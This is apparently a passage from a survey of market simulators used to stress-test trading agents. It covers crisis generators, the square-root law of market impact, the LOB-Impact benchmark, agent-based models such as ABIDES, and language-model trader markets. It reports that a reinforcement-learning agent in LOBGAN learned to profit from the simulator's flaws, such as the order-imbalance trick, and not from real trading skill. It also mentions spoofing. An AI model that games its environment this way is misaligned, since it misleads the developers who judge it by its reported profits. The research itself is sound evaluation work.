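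If the training data lack a crisis, researchers can write its rules by hand. *FinStressTS* (2026), a benchmark for forecasting models, builds abrupt and lasting changes in market conditions into its artificial data instead of learning them from real prices. Experts and language models can also write scenarios, and an adversary can search for harmful ones. These methods can go beyond the historical record, but the test result then depends on the author's choices. For example, in *Interpretable Allocation and Model-Predictive Rebalancing of Equity Portfolios*, a rebalancing method increased final wealth in most combinations of settings when the stress scenarios had no sudden jumps, but in only about half when they did.

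### Training before the crisis

Researchers can test whether a generator can anticipate a crisis by training it on earlier data and comparing its output with what happened next. Engel and colleagues trained generators on S&P 500 stocks from 1962 to 2004 and tested them on 2005 to 2026, which includes the 2008 financial crisis and the crash of March 2020. They compared how often daily moves exceeded three standard deviations in the generated and real data, and measured the error in the average loss on the worst 1% of days for random portfolios.

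| Method | Generated extreme moves per real one | Error in average worst-day loss |
|---|---|---|
| Reshuffled real days from 1962–2004 | 0.38 | 51% |
| Engel and colleagues' method | 0.33 | 51% |
| Flow matching | 0.30 | 58% |
| GAN | 0.66 | 55% |
| Diffusion | 1.23 | 38% |
| Normal distribution | 0.21 | 71% |

The reshuffled real days in the first row reproduce the training period exactly, yet they contained only 38% of the extreme moves that followed. A perfect generator of the earlier market would have had the same problem, even though its training data included October 1987. Diffusion came closest, but its results varied widely from one training run to the next, and in another of the paper's experiments its error was 244%. It probably came close here because it tends to exaggerate extreme moves and the later period happened to be more turbulent.

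The data preparation may account for part of the gap. Engel and colleagues set a stock's returns to zero whenever the stock was outside the index. Many stocks in the 2004 index joined it long after 1962, so the training data would contain long runs of zeros and appear less volatile than the market was.

*Discovery of Diverse and Realistic Financial Tail-Risk Using Generative Flow Networks* (Serruya and Katz, 2026) separately holds out the dot-com crash, the 2008 crisis and the pandemic. Its system, GRID, generates twelve monthly changes in six variables, including interest rates, trading volumes and an index of expected volatility. For each crisis, a forecaster trained only on earlier data steers GRID towards conditions that seem bad for shares.

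They then compared the 50 riskiest scenarios for each crisis with what had happened. The average correlation was 0.27 for the dot-com crash, 0.28 for 2008 and 0.43 for the pandemic, and the best single scenarios reached 0.38, 0.56 and 0.53. For 2008, GRID did better than a method based on reinforcement learning, which averaged −0.56. But a correlation of 0.56 accounts for only about a third of the variation, and picking the best of 50 scenarios after the event makes any method look better than it is. Correlation also ignores size, so a scenario with falls a tenth as large as the real ones could score just as well.

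GRID also limits each monthly change to sizes found in its training data. This keeps the scenarios plausible, but it rules out the record-breaking months by which people often recognise a new crisis. The monthly steps are too coarse to show how an agent would cope with a crash that unfolds over days.

Crises differ so much that training on one may prepare a model poorly for the next. *Systemic Risk Radar* (2025) tested a neural network that looks for signs of a coming crash in the correlations between stocks. During the pandemic it scored 0 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5, so it ranked every crash day as less dangerous than every other day. The paper explains that correlations built up gradually before the dot-com and 2008 crashes, whereas the pandemic hit the market from outside. *Depth-Efficient Quantum Topological Data Analysis for Regime-Specific Detection of Financial Stress* (2026)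 found a similar reversal in a different crash detector, but notes that settings chosen for an earlier period could be the cause. Both systems detect crashes rather than generate them, but a generator that had learned only the gradual build-up would likewise leave out crashes that start outside the market.

*Generating Financial Time Series by Matching Random Convolutional Features* (2026) suggests retraining the generator after detecting a market shift, although its tests kept one generator fixed throughout. But retraining needs data from the new regime, and by the time those data exist, the agent has already been trading in it.

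None of these studies trained a generator of daily prices or order books on data up to February 2020 and checked whether it could produce the following month. *Beyond Monte Carlo* and Cetingoz and Lehalle both included the pandemic in their training data. A simple check would be to generate 10,000 paths from the eve of the crash and count how many fell at least as far and as fast as the S&P 500, which lost 34% in 23 trading days. The researcher would also have to run the generator from just before many quiet months, because a generator that predicts a crash every month would pass the first check.

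## Does the generated market respond realistically to the agent's own orders?

A generated crash can look exactly like a real one and still be a poor test of an agent that places large orders, because those orders would change the crash. *Conditional Generators for Limit Order Book Environments* (Coletta, Jerome et al., 2023) distinguishes realism when a simulated market runs by itself (realism in isolation) from realism when an outside agent trades in it (interactive realism). Replay of historical data has perfect realism in isolation, but neither replay nor a fixed generated price path has any interactive realism.

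A developer can improve replay a little by sending the recorded orders and the agent's orders through the same matching engine. Coletta and colleagues tried this with an agent that bought steadily for five minutes and accounted for about 70% of the trading. Its purchases used up the waiting sell orders, so the price rose. Once it stopped, the recorded orders kept arriving at their old prices and soon pulled the price back to its recorded level. In a generated market that could react to the agent, the price rose less during the buying because the model supplied new sell orders, and part of the rise remained afterwards. This kind of replay can therefore overstate market impact while an agent is trading and understate it afterwards.

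### The square-root law

Researchers who study real metaorders have found that impact roughly follows a square-root law:

I = σ × Y × (Q/V)^0.5

I is the expected price change from the start to the end of the metaorder, σ is the stock's daily volatility, Q is the number of shares in the metaorder and V is the day's trading volume. Y is a constant, about 0.5 in real markets. For a metaorder of 1% of the day's volume in a stock with 2% volatility, I is 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 10 basis points, which is 5 cents on a $50 share.

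| Metaorder as a share of the day's volume | Impact under the square-root law | Impact if it grew in a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 5 basis points | 2.5 basis points |
| 1% | 10 | 10 |
| 4% | 20 | 40 |
| 9% | 30 | 90 |

The last column shows what the Kyle model, a classic theory of trading, would predict if it agreed with the square-root law at 1%. In *The Square-Root Law of Market Impact*, the physicist Bouchaud calls the square-root shape surprising and says it seems to hold across a wide variety of markets. Average impact depends on the total amount traded and barely on the schedule, provided the trader's share of the market isn't too large.

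Because the price moves gradually, the trader pays less than the full impact on most of the shares. The average impact under the law is two thirds of the final impact, or 6.7 basis points in the example. On a $10 million purchase that is about $6,700, a cost that simple replay leaves out.

Nigmatulin and colleagues attribute the square-root shape of price impact to other traders refilling the order book during a metaorder, a large order split into many small ones. After each small order, new orders arrive and part of the price change fades before the next one. Under the square-root law, 100 equal orders move the price only 10 times as far as a single order, whereas they would move it 100 times as far if nothing faded. The refilling also brings the price part of the way back after the metaorder ends. In real markets, impact falls to about two thirds of its peak after one or two times the metaorder's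 duration, and to about half after ten times its duration.

Nobody can directly observe the impact of a single real order, because there is no record of the same day without it. In a simulator, a researcher can run the same day with and without the order and measure the difference in price.

### One model in place of every other trader

*Learning to simulate realistic limit order book markets from data as a World Agent* (Coletta, Moulin and colleagues, 2022) trains a single model to simulate the whole market. Simulating each trader separately would require knowing their strategies, which exchanges' anonymous data don't show. A 2021 version could only add limit orders, which make up about half of all trading actions. The 2022 "world agent" could also send market orders and cancel or replace existing orders.

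Before each order, the world agent receives a short summary of the market, including the spread, recent price changes and the balance between buying and selling. An outside agent's orders change this summary, and therefore what the world agent does next.

The 2023 study by Coletta and colleagues examined the GAN version, called LOBGAN, more closely. When an outside agent bought with market orders, the price path had roughly the shape found in real markets. The price rose quickly at first and then more slowly, and about two thirds of the peak increase remained after the buying stopped.

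Limit orders, however, moved LOBGAN's price more than market orders did, which the researchers hadn't expected. One reason was that LOBGAN relied too heavily on a single input:

imbalance = waiting buy shares / (waiting buy shares + waiting sell shares)

Order book imbalance is the fraction of shares at the best buying and selling prices that belong to buy orders. In real markets, a high imbalance often comes before a price rise. Suppose 200 shares are waiting on each side, for an imbalance of 0.5. If an agent adds a buy order for 600 shares at the best buying price, the imbalance rises to 0.8 and LOBGAN generates orders that push the price up, even though the added demand came only from the agent.

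### Making money from a simulator's mistakes

A trading agent can exploit a flaw like this without any knowledge of markets. Coletta and colleagues wrote a strategy that kept a large buy order and a much smaller sell order in the book for ten minutes. The price rose while the strategy bought shares, and the strategy made a profit even after selling them all at the end.

Another strategy exploited the fact that LOBGAN priced its orders by their distance from the best price in the book. If the lowest sell order was at $101 and the agent added a small one at $99, LOBGAN placed its later sell orders around $99 too. The agent could push the price down this way while profiting from a larger sell order. Market making was also easier than in real markets, where it can be very profitable but takes more effort. A very basic market maker made money consistently by offering to buy and sell at fixed distances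 from the best prices and updating its orders every five seconds.

The researchers then trained a reinforcement-learning agent that could see only its own holdings and the spread. It learned on its own to combine market making with the imbalance trick. A developer who looked only at its profits would have mistaken this for real trading skill.

They built three new versions of LOBGAN to remove the flaws.

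| Version | Imbalance strategy | Basic market maker | Market without an outside agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Makes money | Makes money | Resembles real data |
| More inputs about the market | Roughly breaks even | Loses money | Slightly better price paths |
| Same, without imbalance at the best prices | Can't control the price | Loses a little | Prices move over 20% from the opening |
| Same, with imbalance measured at a random depth | Loses heavily | Loses heavily | Prices move around 10% from the opening |

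The last two versions were harder to exploit but produced price trends that were too strong. None of the versions changed how LOBGAN priced its orders, and other, untested tricks may also be profitable.

Coletta and colleagues would rather have a simulator that is too hard to profit from than one that is too easy. They recommend running a trading agent in several models and perhaps judging it by the worst result. A trading firm can also run agents whose real profits it already knows and check whether the simulator gives similar figures. This seems a particularly good check because it compares the simulator with a real market, but few academics have the records to do it.

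### MarS and TradeFM

Two larger generators gave more encouraging results. *MarS* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulator from Microsoft Research Asia that generates orders for Chinese stocks and matches them with the user's own. In 624,000 simulated runs, four types of trading agent bought different amounts over five minutes. The agents split each purchase into ten parts, and for each part they waited 25 seconds for sellers, then bought more aggressively for five seconds. The price impact followed the square-root law and, as expected, was larger for agents that traded more aggressively.

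MarS's result covers purchases of up to about 0.2% of market volume. The paper checks that impact is proportional to the square root of Q/V, the purchase's share of market volume. This tests the shape of the curve but not its size, so a simulator whose impact was ten times too large could pass. In the paper's illustrated example, impact is the gap between the simulated price and the recorded one. The agents only bought, so if the researchers measured every run this way, any upward drift in MarS's prices unrelated to their purchases would also have counted as impact.

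Li and colleagues also trained an agent in MarS to buy a large number of shares within five minutes. At first it paid about 6 basis points more than the best fixed strategy, and by the end it paid 2 to 6 basis points less. But MarS also generated the prices, and given the LOBGAN results, it is hard to tell whether such an agent has learned how to trade or how to exploit its simulator.

MarS can also follow a script. If the user asks for a "sharp drop", a language model writes code that finds similar falls in past data, and their minute-by-minute returns guide the simulation. MarS generates several possible batches of orders for each minute and chooses the one closest to the script. In scripted runs, the correlation between the simulated price and the target path was 0.47 without an outside agent and 0.33 with one trading. A market that reacts to an agent will inevitably stray somewhat from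 the script, but the script may also distort the reaction. If an agent's buying slows a scripted crash, MarS may choose orders that push the price back down, which real traders would have no reason to do.

The test of TradeFM, J.P. Morgan's generator, was much smaller. Kawawa-Beaudan and colleagues added buy or sell orders at ten times their normal frequency for one sample stock and averaged ten runs. The price moved in the right direction, rising when they added buy orders and falling when they added sell orders. But a matching engine could produce the same result without a model, because the extra buy orders would use up the sell orders. They acknowledge that, in their simulations generally, they haven't fully separated the model's contribution from the simulator's.

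Nigmatulin and colleagues make the same criticism of earlier tests, including MarS's. A metaorder affects the market mechanically, by removing orders from the book, and indirectly, because other traders react. In a generated market, the model generates the other traders' orders, so a test of the model has to measure the indirect effect separately.

The model also needs up-to-date information to respond realistically. Zhang and colleagues offer their generator M3 for stress tests and impact analysis, but it reads the order book only at the start of each window of orders. They chose this design to stop errors in the simulated book from feeding back into the model. If an agent empties the book halfway through a window, M3 has the earlier orders as input but doesn't read the new state of the book until the next window.

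### The LOB-Impact benchmark

The 2026 LOB-Impact benchmark is the most thorough test so far of how generated markets react to an agent's own orders. Nigmatulin and colleagues tested five neural generators, all state-space models, on five US stocks, using data from January 2026 that the models had not been trained on.

The researchers inserted a metaorder of 100 small market orders into each simulated market. For AMD, each order was for about 20 shares, the median size of a market order in that stock. The model generated around 400 messages between one inserted order and the next, so that the metaorder made up 10% of all market orders. A full run took about 40,000 messages. They did this 1,024 times for buying and 1,024 times for selling, spread over 20 trading days, and combined the results:

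impact = ½ × (price change when buying − price change when selling)

Taking half the difference between the price changes for a buy and a sell metaorder removes any drift unrelated to the metaorder. For example, if a model's price falls by 10 basis points on its own and a metaorder moves it by 30, the price changes by +20 for a buy and −40 for a sell. Half the difference is 30 basis points, which is the metaorder's actual impact.

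To isolate the model's learned reaction, they repeated every run with the metaorder hidden from the model. The inserted orders still traded in the simulator, but the model received a message history and an order book without them, so any impact in the hidden runs had to be mechanical. On AMD, the visible metaorders had 5 to 26 times as much impact as the hidden ones, and the ratio was at least 3 for every model on every stock. The models had learned to react to trades, although they were trained only to predict the next message.

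To test relaxation, the researchers inserted ten orders and then let the market run for ten times as long without inserting more. The table gives the results for AMD.

| | Exponent | Y | Impact at the end, relative to the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real markets | 0.5 | 0.5 | about 0.5 |
| S5-120M | 0.66 | 2.2 | 1.19 |
| S5-4k | 0.79 | 4.0 | 1.15 |
| Mamba3 | 0.87 | 7.7 | 1.16 |
| GDN | 0.90 | 8.6 | 0.88 |
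| Mamba3-4k | 0.93 | 8.4 | 1.36 |
| Replay with a simple shift rule | 0.81 | 1.5 | 0.95 |

The exponent replaces the 0.5 in the square-root law. Doubling a metaorder multiplies its impact by 1.41 in a real market, but by 1.58 with S5-120M and 1.91 with Mamba3-4k. The values of Y are 4 to 17 times the real one. In the simulations, buying only about 2,000 AMD shares moved the price by 17 to 70 basis points. Dividing by those multiples suggests a real impact of about 4 basis points.

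The last row of the table is a baseline with no neural network. It replays recorded orders and shifts all later prices whenever the metaorder uses up the orders at the best price in the book. Its exponent falls in the middle of the neural models' range, but the size of its impact is closer to reality than any neural model's.

In four of the five neural models, the metaorder's impact was larger at the end than when the order finished, so the price kept moving in the same direction after trading stopped. In GDN, the impact fell slightly, but the researchers don't count this as relaxation because GDN's price also drifts a long way when nobody is trading against it.

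| Stock | Range of exponents | Impact compared with real markets |
|---|---|---|
| AMD | 0.66–0.93 | 4–17 times |
| Microsoft | 0.63–0.86 | 6–18 times |
| Google | 0.73–1.21 | 3–25 times |
| Nvidia | 0.97–1.15 | 15–38 times |
| Electronic Arts | 0.84–1.12 | 24–99 times |

Every exponent was too high, and none of the 25 combinations of model and stock showed credible relaxation. The models exaggerated impact most for Electronic Arts, the one stock they had not trained on.

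The researchers suspect that the models' memory is too short. A model can bring a price back only if it retains information about where the price was before the metaorder began. Three of the models used windows of 500 messages and the other two used 4,000, while a metaorder in AMD lasts 40,000 messages. The two models with longer windows did no better, but their windows still covered only a tenth of the metaorder, so the explanation remains untested.

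### Why better imitation can mean a worse response

The usual scores for generated data can't detect these errors because they measure a market in which no outsider is trading. In the LOB-Impact tests, a plain recording has one of the best scores even though it doesn't react to anything. The 500-message windows used for those scores would also contain only one or two of the orders inserted into AMD.

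On Microsoft, Mamba3-4k matched the real data best of the neural models, but it had the highest exponent and the largest impact. S5-4k matched the data worst, yet it had the second-lowest exponent and less than half of Mamba3-4k's impact. The relationship varied by stock. On Google, models with better scores tended to have more realistic exponents.

In real markets, buy orders tend to follow buy orders, partly because large traders split up their purchases. A model can imitate the market better by learning this pattern, but it will then generate more buying after an inserted purchase. If it hasn't also learned how other traders refill the order book, nothing offsets the extra buying and the price keeps rising. Both Mamba models on AMD fit this description, since their runs of buying and selling were longer than those in the real data.

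A deeper problem with learning reactions from recorded data may be that the model responds to an inserted order as if there were news behind it. Some real buyers know something about the company, so the price rises after they buy partly because they were right. An inserted order contains no such information, but it looks the same in the data. More data of the same kind wouldn't fix this. A record of which orders were placed for reasons unrelated to the company would help, but public data don't include one.

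### How a wrong response misleads a tester

If a simulator overstates how much an agent's orders move the price, a good agent can fail the test. Suppose an agent has to sell a holding during a crash, and its sales would move a real market by 10 basis points. In a simulator with 15 times the real impact, the same sales would move the price by 1.5%, which could be enough to break a drawdown limit. The developer might then make the agent sell more slowly, which would leave it holding more shares in a real crash.

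The same simulator can also make a bad agent look profitable. Suppose an agent buys shares, waits ten times as long as it spent buying, and then sells them all. In the simulator, suppose the price rises in a straight line by 50 basis points during the buying and then by another 16% of that, as Mamba3's did on AMD. In the real market, suppose it rises by 4 basis points along a square-root curve and then falls back by half. All figures are in basis points from the starting price, before fees and the spread.

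| | Simulated market | Real market |
|---|---|---|
| Average price paid | +25 | +2.7 |
| Price when the agent starts selling | +58 | +2 |
| Average price received | +33 | −0.7 |
| Profit or loss | +8 | −3.3 |

A reinforcement-learning agent could discover this in training and do it repeatedly. Nigmatulin and colleagues conclude that today's generators are unsuitable for training agents that carry out large orders, because they can reward trading schedules that would do badly in a real market. Tests that use these generators have the same weakness. The errors matter less for an agent that trades a few shares at a time, unless the generator has a flaw like LOBGAN's that lets small orders move the price.

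### Reaction in a thin market

The LOB-Impact results are limited to one exchange, one month, one order size and one trading rate, and every inserted order was a market order. LOB-Impact reports only AMD in detail, and warns that an unusual month could shift an exponent by more than its stated margin of error. It didn't test MarS or TradeFM, which may respond more realistically than the five models it tested.

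All this evidence comes from fairly ordinary trading, which is a larger gap for a stress test. The square-root law is an average over real metaorders, most of them executed in working markets. The sell order in the 2010 flash crash was 1.3% of the day's volume, according to the exchange's owner. With a volatility of 2% and a Y of 0.5, the law predicts an impact of about 11 basis points, but the market fell by several percent in a few minutes. Either other traders caused nearly all of the fall, or the law does not hold when the order book is almost empty.

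A simulator could therefore follow the law perfectly and still be wrong about the minutes that matter most. To check, a researcher would have to insert metaorders into a generated market that had already lost most of its buyers. The researcher would have few real cases to compare the results with, because large traders tend to avoid selling at such moments.

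## What do simulations built from many traders add?

An agent-based simulation, built from many simulated traders, can show why buyers disappear in a crash, which is hard to work out from a learned generator. A tester can change one of the traders' rules, run the same day again and see whether the crash still happens. But somebody has to write those rules, and market data rarely show whether they are right.

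### How ABIDES works

Byrd, Hybinette and Balch (2019), in *ABIDES*, describe an open-source simulator that can run tens of thousands of traders at once. The exchange is one of the participants. It keeps the limit order book and answers messages modelled on those of the real Nasdaq exchange. Traders have to send it a question or an order and wait for the reply. A central program holds each message in a queue until it is due:

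arrival time = time the agent saw the market + thinking time + network delay

If a language-model agent sees a price at 10:00:00, takes three seconds to decide and has a network delay of 5 milliseconds, its order arrives at 10:00:03.005. By then, faster traders may have bought the shares it wanted. A replay that fills orders at the price the agent saw leaves out this possibility.

Simulated markets usually contain a mix of four kinds of trader. Market makers offer to buy and sell at the same time and earn the spread. Value traders buy when the price is below their estimate of the asset's value. Momentum traders buy after rises and sell after falls, and noise traders buy and sell at random. The example momentum trader in ABIDES runs once a minute, fits a straight line to recent prices and trades on the price the line projects. Its background traders combine value trading with replay. Each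 one receives a slightly inaccurate reading of the latest recorded price, combines it with its earlier estimate, and places a limit order if the simulated price differs from its new estimate.

Each simulated trader has its own sequence of random numbers, so adding an order doesn't change the numbers other traders draw. Any difference between a run with the order and a run without it is therefore due to the order.

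Byrd and colleagues compared such runs, using 100 background traders and one large buy order in IBM shares. The price rose, and the effect lasted well after the order. In repeated trials, the buyer's average profit grew from $2,633 when it ordered 30% of the shares on offer near the best price to $12,502 when it ordered 190% of them. They attribute the larger profit to the price rise that the order caused. The buyer placed only one order and never sold, so the profit was unrealized. A tester who judged an agent by such profits would reward it for pushing the price up.

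### How one sell order becomes a crash

*High-Frequency Financial Market Simulation and Flash Crash Scenarios Analysis* (Gao, Vytelingum and colleagues, 2024) recreates the 2010 flash crash with five kinds of simulated trader. The simulated market advances in steps of a tenth of a second.

| Trader | Rule |
|---|---|
| Value trader | Buys below the estimated value and sells above it |
| Slow momentum trader | Follows the longer trend |
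| Fast momentum trader | Follows the last few price changes |
| Noise trader | Buys or sells at random |
| Market maker | Offers to buy and sell until its holding reaches a limit, then sells out and pauses |

The two momentum groups have different values of α, a number that sets how quickly they update their view of the trend:

new trend = (1 − α) × old trend + α × latest price change

With α at 0.9, as for the fast group, a sudden fall of $1 changes the trend by 90 cents at once. The slow group has an α of 0.01, so its trend changes by one cent. The value traders' total demand depends on the gap between the estimated value V and the price P:

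demand = a × (V − P) + b × (V − P)³

The cubed term brings in many more buyers when the price is far too low. With the settings for 6 May 2010, widening the gap from 1 to 2 nearly quadruples demand.

An invented example shows how these rules can produce a crash. Suppose 10,000 contracts traded in the past minute, so a program that sells 9% of volume sells 900 in the next. Market makers, who together can hold 2,000 contracts, buy them all and reach their limit in a little over two minutes. These were the market's most dependable buyers, but now they cancel their buy orders and start to sell the 2,000. The market then has to absorb 2,900 contracts instead of 900.

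The price drops, so fast momentum traders sell too. This trading raises the volume, which speeds up the program. The market makers' 2,000 contracts alone add 180 to its next target. Value traders would buy at these prices, but each acts only at set intervals, so the price keeps falling until enough of them have bought.

In Gao and colleagues' simulation, the selling program starts at 14:30 and aims for 9% of the previous minute's volume, as the real one did. They fitted most of the other settings to that morning's trading. The simulated price then fell and recovered much as the real price had, although they judged this by eye from a single run.

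Across many runs of the simulation with different settings, the crash was smaller when value traders acted more often. Raising the selling program's share of volume or the market makers' holding limit could make the crash larger or smaller, depending on the setting's starting value. A developer therefore can't assume that a slower selling program is always safer.

The result shows only that the regulators' account of the crash could be right, because Gao and colleagues built the selling program into the model, then tuned the program, the market makers' limit and the value traders' timing until a realistic crash appeared. They also estimated the "true" value from the real prices of the day they were simulating, which probably explains some of the resemblance to the real crash.

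Other simulations produce crashes in different ways. Paddrik, Hayes and colleagues used traders with almost no strategy in *An agent based model of the E-Mini S&P 500* (2012), and Kårvik, Noss and colleagues studied fast traders in *The deeds of speed* (2018), written for the Bank of England. In *Rock around the Clock* (2014), fast traders cause crashes by widening the spread and all selling at once. When they cancel orders more often, crashes become more frequent but shorter, so a rule against cancelling could make crashes rarer but longer.

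In *Understanding Flash Crash Contagion and Systemic Risk* (2018), market makers stop trading when the price trend over one minute exceeds 24 ticks (the smallest price steps), whereas Gao and colleagues' market makers stop when they hold too large a position. An agent that moved the price quickly with a few small orders could drive market makers away in the first model without doing so in the second.

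### Rules a tester can change, but has to assume

In an agent-based simulation, the tester can remove the market makers or double their limit and leave everything else alone. This isn't possible with a learned generator, which has no separate market makers. It may have learned that buy orders become scarce after a steep fall, but the reason is spread over millions of parameters. The simulated traders' rules also still work in conditions that have never occurred, such as a market with a hundred selling programs, although nobody can check the outcome against real data.

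Simulated traders usually imitate ordinary trading less well than generative models do. In Berti and colleagues' comparison, described earlier, the simulated traders' data were less useful for training a price forecaster than data from the diffusion model TRADES, especially for Intel shares.

The choice of traders can also determine the outcome of a test. *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies* (2019) cites a simulation by Wang and Wellman in which spoofing, or placing large fake orders, moves the price. The fake orders could mislead the traders in that simulation because they learned from other traders' orders. The background traders in ABIDES look only at the last trade and their own estimate of value, so a fake order that never trades wouldn't affect them directly. An agent that had learned to spoof might therefore look harmless in that market.

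### Why a good fit doesn't identify the right model

Calibration means choosing a simulation's settings so that its output resembles real data. Gao and colleagues adjusted seven settings to make this distance as small as possible:

distance = w₁ × tail gap + w₂ × volatility gap + w₃ × return gap + w₄ × clustering gap

Each gap is the difference between simulated and real data on one of four measures: how fat the tails are, how volatile prices are, how well one return predicts later ones, and how strongly volatile moments cluster. The weights w are smaller for measures that vary a lot in real data.

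To test the fit, they reshuffled blocks of real returns many times and found the range that contained the 95% of these samples closest to the real data. The model passed if more than 5% of simulated runs fell inside that range. The shares were 18%, 42%, 8% and 62% for 3, 4, 5 and 6 May 2010, so the model passed on all four days. But on 5 May, 92% of simulated runs were further from the real data than 95% of the reshuffled samples, and on 3 May, no run had a realistic level of volatility.

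The fitted settings also change sharply from day to day. The strength of the fast momentum traders was 0.03 on 3 May, 0.68 on 4 May, 0.06 on 5 May and 0.99 on 6 May. It seems more likely that several combinations of settings fit about equally well than that the mix of traders really changed that much overnight, though it may have.

Suppose, for example, that noise traders' net orders typically vary by S shares a minute, and it takes D shares to move the price by one cent. Volatility is then S/D cents a minute.

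| | S | D | Volatility | Price fall when an agent sells 1,000 shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market A | 1,000 | 500 | 2 cents | 2 cents |
| Market B | 4,000 | 2,000 | 2 cents | 0.5 cents |

A researcher can't distinguish the two markets by price alone, even though the agent's order does four times as much damage in the first. Data on trading volume would be enough to distinguish them, but a simulation with five kinds of trader and dozens of settings would need many more such measures.

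Researchers have made this criticism for a decade. In *The Problem of Calibrating an Agent-Based Model of High-Frequency Trading*, Platt and Gebbie (2016) used a simple model of fast and slow traders to show how checks based on stylised facts can be inadequate. *A Comparison of Economic Agent-Based Model Calibration Methods* (2019) observes that very many models with widely different rules reproduce similar sets of stylised facts, so they can't be used to show which model is best.

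If different settings fit equally well, a researcher can't be sure which of them caused a change, as *A simple learning agent interacting with an agent-based market model* (2022) warns. This weakens the main advantage of agent-based simulation. *Can Agent-Based Models Probe Market Microstructure?* (2016) also questions experiments that vary settings with only a weak link to real data. Coletta and colleagues' advice to run an agent in several models therefore also applies here.

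### Traders that learn their rules from data

Hybrid simulators keep the population of traders but learn their behaviour from data. In *An Interactive Simulation Framework by Ensemble Imitation Learning Agents* (AAAI conference, 2026), Zhang and Yu divide several years of minute-by-minute prices of a Nasdaq-100 fund into rising, falling and flat periods. They use later prices to label the right action at each minute, such as buying before a rise of 10%. Ten small neural networks, each trained on a different period, learn to imitate those actions using only what was visible at the time. Another network turns the ten traders' actions into the next price change. A trading agent then learns in this market, where its orders join those of the ten traders.

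Over 12 periods of recorded prices, the trained agent had an average return of 1.98% and an average largest drawdown of 4.97%, against 0.96% and 9.11% for simply holding the fund. A second agent, trained on recorded data, is a weak comparison because it did almost exactly as well as holding the fund and so had probably learned to buy and hold.

These results provide little evidence about whether the simulated market reacts realistically. It has no order book or market makers, so it can't simulate market makers withdrawing. Its traders also learned from an imaginary expert who knew future prices, so they may not behave much like real traders.

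### Markets populated by language models

Other researchers use language models as traders, so rumours and written news can affect the market. *TwinMarket* (2025) connects 100 GPT-4o traders in a social network and has them trade ten stock indexes from June to November 2023. Rumours and self-fulfilling beliefs moved prices in the simulation. But most of those months fall before GPT-4o's training cutoff, so the model may have memorised part of what happened.

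*Can Large Language Models Trade?* (Lopez-Lira, 2025) uses a market with one imaginary share, so the models have no real price history to remember. The share pays an expected dividend of $1.40 a round and cash earns 5%, which makes the share worth 1.40 / 0.05, or $28. A short instruction assigns each model the role of value investor, momentum trader or market maker. In one example, the price started at $56 and dropped to $28 in the first round. Other mixes of traders produced bubbles.

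Lopez-Lira's simulator collects all the orders in a round and matches them at the end, because language models answer too slowly for continuous trading. It therefore leaves out the race between fast and slow traders, which was central to the flash-crash simulations.

The traders also followed their instructions even when doing so lost them money. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) used this to make bubbles larger or smaller by changing every trader's instructions at once, and it proposes the method as a tool for regulators. In a stress test, whoever writes the traders' instructions may therefore also be deciding how severe the crash will be.

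In *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested whether such traders change their trading style as theories of real investors predict. In their simulation, 32 traders traded five US stocks through 2024. Every ten trading days, each trader chose between a technical style, which follows prices and volumes, and a fundamental style, which follows company accounts. Half the traders had instructions giving them a particular trait, such as loss aversion.

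The table shows how often a randomly chosen trader with the trait behaved more as theory predicts than a randomly chosen trader without it. A score of 50% means the instruction had no effect.

| Trait | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | DeepSeek | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its style after losses | 84% | 79% | 76% | 79% |
| Follows the majority | 55% | 54% | 55% | 68% |
| Switches to the more profitable style | 68% | 59% | 51% | 51% |
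| Turns to company accounts when prices look wrong | 61% | 48% | 47% | 51% |

Only the first trait had a clear effect in all four models. Two other results, both 68%, just reached statistical significance, but with 16 tests, about one would do so by chance. The study also compares the models with theory rather than with records of real investors, and the models are now old. Testers still have good reason to check that simulated traders react to one another, because an instruction to follow the crowd had no clear effect in three of the four models.

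### When many AI agents act alike

Language models may copy other traders less than people do. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) describes an experiment in which Hansen and Lee gave models a herding test first used on financial professionals. The models followed their private information 61–97% of the time, compared with 46–51% for the professionals. Cascades, in which traders ignore what they know and follow the crowd, appeared in at most 9% of the models' decisions, compared with about 20% for the professionals.

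But agents can act alike without copying, because similar models may interpret the same information in the same way. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven models 64 market situations and looked at the part of each model's trading that the gap between price and value didn't explain. The more capable two models were, the more closely these unexplained parts matched. If N agents each have an unexplained part with variance s², and the average correlation between them is c, the variance of their average is

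c × s² + (1 − c) × s² / N

The second term shrinks as more agents join, but the first does not. Ross and colleagues measured s² at 0.021 and the first term at 0.010, so about half the variance remains no matter how many agents trade.

This did no harm when the agents had accurate information. In a simulated market where the true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90, language models kept the price closer to the value than random traders did. The researchers then had every model read eight comments a round claiming that the stated value was 25–30% too high. In markets containing only language models, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times the baseline. The test was harsh because the comments told the agents which way to trade and every trader in the market had read them.

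Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, simulates AI agents that manage the savings of many clients. Half the agents have a rule that cuts their holdings when volatility rises:

share of normal holdings kept = target volatility / estimated volatility (at most 1)

If an agent's volatility target is 12% and its estimate rises to 24%, it sells half its holdings. All the agents estimate volatility the same way, so many of them sell on the same day. Their selling moves prices, which raises the estimate and causes more selling. In addition, 30% of the agents halve their holdings after a 15% drawdown. Each rule is a sensible way to protect one client, and an agent that used it could easily pass if tested alone.

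Kohli measures the five-day market fall that agents cause in their worst 1% of cases. This fall is 0.62% when agents hold 1% of the market, 1.41% at 5% and 2.16% at 15%. These falls are 1.47 to 1.90 times as large as those with older automated advisers, which had the same opinions but reviewed each client only once a month. The ratios are imprecise because each setting was run only three times.

Kohli also added the agents to recorded market falls. The table shows the effect when they hold 10% of the market. In the last column, the agents have varied risk limits, spread their sales over five days and face a cap on daily trading.

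| Episode | Fall without agents | Extra fall with agents | Extra fall with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 25.3% | 2.5 points | 0.7 points |
| 2008 | 67.8% | −1.5 points | −1.1 points |
| 2020 | 39.7% | 8.6 points | 2.5 points |
| 2022 | 17.8% | −0.2 points | −0.2 points |

The agents did the most damage in fast crashes. In the long decline of 2008, they sold early and bought again before prices reached their low, so the final fall was slightly smaller.

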